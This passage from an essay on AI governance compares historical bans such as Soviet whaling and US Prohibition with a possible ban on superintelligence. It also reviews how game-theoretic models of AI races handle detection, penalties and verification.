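Whaling countries formed the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to make the industry more sustainable through quotas and size limits. The Soviet Union helped set the rules and then broke them. *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, found that the country killed at least 338,336 whales in the Antarctic over 40 years but reported 185,778, leaving out about 45% of the catch. The paper put the Soviet Union's illegal catch worldwide at about 180,000. In 1961 alone, Soviet fleets killed 9,619 humpback whales south of New Zealand and reported 302, according to Inverse.

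Soviet inspectors usually travelled with the whaling fleets, but they routinely ignored illegal catches and worked mainly to help meet production targets. Profit can't easily explain the cheating, because the industry probably never made one, according to Inverse. Moscow demanded ever larger catches, and captains met the demand by killing protected whales. A model that treats a country or company as a single player can miss the pressures on the people within it. A fine on the Soviet government might have had little effect on captains who still had to meet their targets.

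*Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic, 1947-1972* describes how the Soviet Union also delayed a system of international observers for years. The system began in 1972 and put an observer on every whaling fleet. The worst of the cheating then ended, but some continued. Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 whales in the system's first year, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. That number covers only a newly discovered set of blue whale catches, so the total was probably higher.

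Soviet and Japanese whalers monitored each other, which was a weakness because both had reasons to overlook violations. Two AI companies that evaluated each other's models might have similar reasons. It is also hard to tell how much the observers achieved, because whalers had already destroyed so many whale populations that fewer whales were left to catch illegally.

### Alcohol prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. Reliable sales figures don't exist for those years, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated how much people drank from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. They found that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to about 60% to 70% of that level over the next several years.

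Later estimates vary. Miron (*The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, 1999) concluded that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and may have increased it. Dills and Miron (*Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, 2003) found that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, by about 10% to 20%. Both results suggest that the large initial fall didn't last.

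Millions of people still wanted to drink. *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes massive, open violation of the law, with alcohol readily available in most of the country. People could make gin in a bathtub, so shutting down one supplier made little difference. Miron suggests that evading the law may have cost black-market suppliers so little that prices didn't rise much.

The Cato Institute cites much larger price rises, of more than 700% for beer but only 270% for spirits. Even if these figures are right, the difference suggests another reason the ban was hard to enforce. Spirits are easier to hide than beer because they are more compact, so producers switched to them. A limit on computing would likewise encourage AI developers to look for ways to build capable models with fewer chips.

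Prohibition failed even though the government could detect and punish offences. Its failure is a poor guide to frontier AI while training requires data centres that use as much electricity as a city, but it would become a much better one if people could train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

### How frontier AI compares

The table compares these activities with nuclear weapons and frontier AI. The entries are broad judgements, and the last column shows how quickly a single breach could cause an irreversible result.

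| Activity | Size of the gain | Capable actors | Visibility of inputs | Substitutes | Time until one breach is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | Large for traders and planters | Many shipowners | High, but navies often couldn't search ships | Free labour, at a higher cost | Immediate for the victims, but one voyage didn't defeat the ban |
| CFCs | Modest | Many chemical producers | Low for hidden factories, but emissions are detectable | Good and fairly cheap | Years of large emissions |
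| Whaling | Doubtful profits, but strong pressure to meet targets | A few national fleets | High for ships, low for catches | Other oils and meat | Years, as populations collapse |
| Alcohol | Large in total, small for many sellers | Thousands or more | Low | Few that drinkers wanted | One breach has little effect |
| Nuclear weapons | Security and influence | Dozens of countries | High for large facilities, lower for hidden ones | Protection by an ally | Usually years to build a bomb, which a country can later dismantle |
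| Frontier AI | Possibly trillions of dollars or military dominance | A few companies, mostly in two countries | High for chips and large data centres, low for better algorithms | Existing models for many uses, but none for dominance | Unknown, possibly months |

Frontier AI is easier to police than alcohol because few organisations can develop it and they all need specialised chips. In some ways it is also easier to police than the trade in CFCs, since a chemical company can set up a small illegal factory, while a new AI developer depends on a handful of suppliers for advanced chips.

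AI is harder to police in several other ways. The possible gain is much larger than from any of the banned trades, and the most powerful governments may want it for themselves. Better algorithms could reduce the need for visible equipment. With most of the trades, governments also had time to improve detection and enforcement after a breach, because no single slaving voyage or illegal shipment of whiskey could make later enforcement pointless.

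The harm from CFCs is roughly proportional to how much people release, so preventing 95% of the emissions prevents about 95% of the harm. A ban on superintelligence is different if the first successful violation brings permanent dominance or a loss of control. In the next table, each attempt to break a ban has the same independent chance of being stopped.

| Share of attempts stopped | Harm remaining if it depends on volume | Chance that at least one of 3 attempts succeeds | Chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds |
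|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 99% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 18% |

By this standard, several of the bans were very weak for much of their history. Slave shipments from 1811 to 1850 were only about a third below their 1790s level, and Miron and Zwiebel estimate that Prohibition eventually reduced drinking by only 30% to 40%. A ban on superintelligence this weak would almost certainly fail if many developers tried to break it.

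The small number of frontier developers partly makes up for this. With 20 attempts, raising the share stopped from 95% to 99% lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 64% to 18%. Reducing the number of attempts to three lowers it to 14%, even if inspection still stops only 95%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that the first superintelligence wouldn't give its owner a decisive advantage. If they're right, these figures matter less, and governments could respond to a breach as they did to the illegal CFC-11, by finding the source and shutting it down. But they would need to act before the harm became permanent.

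## Why the models leave enforcement out

Bans on profitable trades depended heavily on whether anyone could catch and punish violators. Formal arguments about AI often leave out both detection and punishment, though less consistently than critics of the impossibility argument might expect.

### How common the omission is

The table below compares twelve formal arguments about AI races published between 2016 and 2026. Earlier sections described ten of them. Of the other two, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models rewards and punishments among competing developers, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons.

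The sample leans towards work on cooperation and deterrence, so it may understate how often other models omit enforcement. It is neither random nor a survey of the field. "Yes" means a term appears in the payoffs, equations or formal conditions, not only in the surrounding text.

| Work | Timing | Detection | Penalty | Cost of verification | Norms | Shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
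| Armstrong and colleagues, 2016 | One choice | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Han and colleagues, 2020 | Over time | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Katzke and Futerman, 2024 | One choice | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Abraham and colleagues, 2025 | Both | Perfect, in one version | Renewed racing, in one version | No | No | Yes |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025 | One choice | No | No | No | No | Yes |
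| Dasdan, 2025 | One choice | Fails by assumption | Fails by assumption | No | No | Yes |
| Roussel and colleagues, 2026 | One choice | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, 2026 | One choice | Yes, with unknown odds | Yes | No | No | No |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 2026 | One choice | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026 | Over time | No | No | No | No | Yes |
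| Fudenberg and Koh, 2026 | Over time | Yes, after a delay | Renewed racing | No | No | Yes |
| *Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026 | Over time | Yes | Renewed racing | Yes | No | Yes |

Half of the twelve models include neither detection nor a penalty. Only one includes a cost for verification. None includes norms, though Han and colleagues list guilt as a subject for later study, and Fudenberg and Koh mention in a footnote that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies cared about the harm a disaster did to society. Ten of the twelve do include a shared catastrophe. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper outside the sample, also found that adding existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

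Arguments for restraint omit enforcement at least as often as arguments against restraint do. Of the six works that include neither detection nor a penalty, four argue that holding back can be in a country's interest, and the other two study the dangers of racing. The two works that call restraint impossible or nearly so both consider enforcement, but one assumes that the prize outweighs any penalty and the other assumes that enforcement fails.

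Informal arguments that AI development cannot be stopped are more prone to omit enforcement and deterrence than formal ones. The online argument from expected reward, Aschenbrenner's chapter and Hunter Ash's post don't include an estimate of the chance of being caught.

Whether a model leaves out enforcement is more closely related to its timing than to its conclusion. Five of the seven works that model a single choice leave out both detection and penalties, while four of the five that unfold over time include both in at least one version. Han and colleagues wrote in 2020 that existing models of AI governance didn't study how incentives could improve safety. By the end of 2026, the sample included one model with delayed detection and another in which countries decide how much monitoring to buy.

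### When the form of the penalty matters

In Han and colleagues' model, two teams race through many rounds towards a large prize. A team can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster. A team that wins without precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the basic model, asked when an outside party would need to enforce safety.

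Suppose skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is below 33%, the group does better when everyone skips them. Above 78%, teams learn to take precautions without any enforcement. Between those figures, everyone would do better if all teams took precautions, but skipping them spreads anyway.

Two familiar remedies fail in this middle range. A team that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move still loses to an unsafe rival, whose head start from the first round is enough to win the prize. Detecting unsafe teams and taking away their earnings for that round makes little difference, because those earnings are small compared with the prize. In the paper's main example, the two teams together earn 4 from the market each round, while the prize averages 100 per round.

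Slowing the unsafe team down works much better. Safe teams can do this by refusing to collaborate with it or by reporting its misconduct, although they also lose some speed. If the sanction is strong enough to stop both teams, the teams that impose it have the advantage throughout the middle range. Such a sanction is closer to deterrence by denial than to a fine, because the unsafe team loses its chance of winning.

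Strong sanctions can do harm when the risk is low, by discouraging fast development that would have benefited everyone. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes the same problem with unconditional sanctions, and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes voluntary commitments to avoid it. Han and colleagues favour rewards while the risk is unknown and penalties once it is clearly high. But their model assumes that a disaster ruins only the team that took the risk and that safe teams always know what their rival did in the previous round, and neither assumption fits a secret superintelligence project.

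### When enforcement fails by assumption

Dasdan lists five conditions that together trap players in what the paper calls a structural tragedy:

- several actors decide independently
- each actor's pursuit of an advantage harms the others
- pursuing an advantage pays whatever the others do
- everyone would prefer that all hold back
- serious barriers prevent enforcement.

Removing any one of them ends the trap. Dasdan therefore gives enforcement a more important role than most of the models that favour restraint do. For AI, however, Dasdan largely assumes enforcement will fail, because developers can copy software and train models covertly. That worry is reasonable for small projects and new algorithms, but much less convincing for frontier training runs. Dasdan also suggests controls on computing may be the most promising approach, but expects better algorithms to erode them.

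The paper's "Tragedy Index" scores each condition at 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and takes the fifth root of their product. AI governance scores 3,981, about four times nuclear security's 1,000, though the abstract calls the difference "orders-of-magnitude". The condition scores are judgements. If AI had the same low score as nuclear security for the number of actors, and enforcement were scored one step easier, AI would also score 1,000.

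The third condition has a deeper problem. Dasdan argues that even a likely winner would prefer shared restraint, because it would probably lose control of its AI, making the expected value of winning negative. But a country that believed this would have no reason to go ahead while its rivals held back. The game would then be a stag hunt, and the third condition would fail. Dasdan acknowledges that leaders may discount the danger and so could still want to race.

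The paper makes predictions that events could refute. One is that no voluntary pause involving the major developers will last 12 months. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 don't refute it, because neither company stopped all development.

### Reasons for the omission

The wish to keep models simple probably explains much of the omission. Abraham and colleagues wanted to give policymakers a simple model with few parameters, and Roussel and colleagues warn that extra detail can make a model opaque. Extra detail can also create technical problems. When Fudenberg and Koh let companies change speed at any moment, they had to add special rules because some pairs of strategies didn't determine what the companies would do next.

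A simple model is a legitimate way to show how one incentive works, but it is an error to treat its result as a forecast if a missing term could reverse it. In the earlier example based on RAND's model, adding a fairly small expected penalty was enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium.

One-round games also leave no time for retaliation. This is a fair simplification if the first breach would settle the contest before anyone could respond, but an author needs to show that it would. Having only one round doesn't explain why a model leaves out fines, since Becker's calculation includes them in a single decision.

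The lack of a world government justifies leaving out court-imposed fines, but it doesn't justify leaving out the rivals' own responses. Han and colleagues also write that sovereignty makes enforcement hard "(if not impossible)", but they conclude from this that someone must design suitable incentives.

Some authors describe the problem first and treat penalties as a policy to study afterwards. Abraham and colleagues, for example, expect incentives to favour acceleration until someone designs ways to coordinate. This order makes sense because a government needs to know what would happen without a policy before it can judge the policy's effect. But it is a mistake to cite the first analysis as proof that penalties must fail, because that analysis left penalties out.

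Other modellers leave penalties out because they think the prize is too large for any penalty to matter. That is legitimate only if they estimate the prize and compare it with penalties that governments could realistically impose. Deterrence is also easy to overlook when it succeeds, as when it keeps a country from starting a nuclear programme.

Self-interest is a weaker explanation. Fudenberg and Koh name Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, among those who have argued that if one company slowed down, a rival would keep going. Yet Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose companies also profit from AI, supported pacing, though critics suspect they would gain from pacing too.

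Authors' interests don't explain the pattern in the table very well either. The paper by Roussel and colleagues has seven authors, two of whom belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's model leaves out detection and penalties, even though a verifiable ban would suit the institute's cause. An author's interests are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't show whether it is wrong.

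### How a wrong prediction can come true

In a coordination game, players' beliefs about each other can decide the outcome. A country that would hold back if it trusted its rival will go ahead if it becomes convinced that no rival can be trusted. Its rival may then do the same, and the race will look like proof that restraint was never possible.

Han and colleagues warn that belief in a race, "whether real or not", can do harm because developers may feel obliged to cut corners. A little pessimism might be enough to cause this. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, one company is slightly ahead of another and considers slowing to a safe pace until its rival catches up.

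| What the two companies do | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|
| The leader slows down, and its rival joins it after catching up | 0.370 |
| Both race from the start | 0.345 |
| The leader slows down, but its rival keeps racing, so the leader starts racing again | 0.340 |

The first figure follows from the paper's formulas, and the paper gives the other two. Slowing down is worth trying if the leader sees at least a 17% chance that its rival will join it. If a popular impossibility argument lowered the leader's estimate from 25% to 10%, the leader would race, even though both companies would have preferred to slow down.

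Pessimism can also make an agreement harder to enforce. Governments that think verification is hopeless have little reason to fund research on it, and several years later the lack of working methods would seem to confirm their view.

Nobody has measured how much impossibility arguments influence the people who run governments and AI companies. These leaders may have decided to race for other reasons and use the arguments to justify it. Optimism about restraint also can't make it work where the payoffs really are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

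### When optimism is the mistake

A country can be in more danger if it wrongly believes that restraint is feasible. The Soviet Union, for example, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States closed its own.

The payoffs in *Agreements Have a Clock* let us compare the two mistakes. Suppose two countries each pay 0.86 for monitoring that they expect to have a 32% chance of detecting a breakout in time, but the real chance is 20%. If one country discovers this weakness, it will cheat, since cheating is worth 2.76 to it and keeping the pause is worth 2.5, both before the cost of monitoring.

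| What the honest country does | Its payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|
| Signs, and monitoring works as expected | 1.64 |
| Refuses to sign, and both countries race | 1.00 |
| Signs, but monitoring is too weak and its rival cheats | −0.18 |

The country loses 0.64 if it refuses an agreement that would have worked and 1.18 if it trusts a weak one, so it should sign only if it is at least 65% sure that the monitoring works. The rest of the world might see the choice differently, because the chance of catastrophe is 40% if both countries race but about 24% if one cheats on the weak agreement. The risk is lower in that case because the other country usually keeps waiting.

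Restraint by one country can also increase the danger for everyone. In the paper's simulation, a leading country slows down while its follower races. Two kinds of domestic safety rule lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe in this simulation but raise the overall risk worldwide. Both rules slow the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which gives the follower time to catch up.
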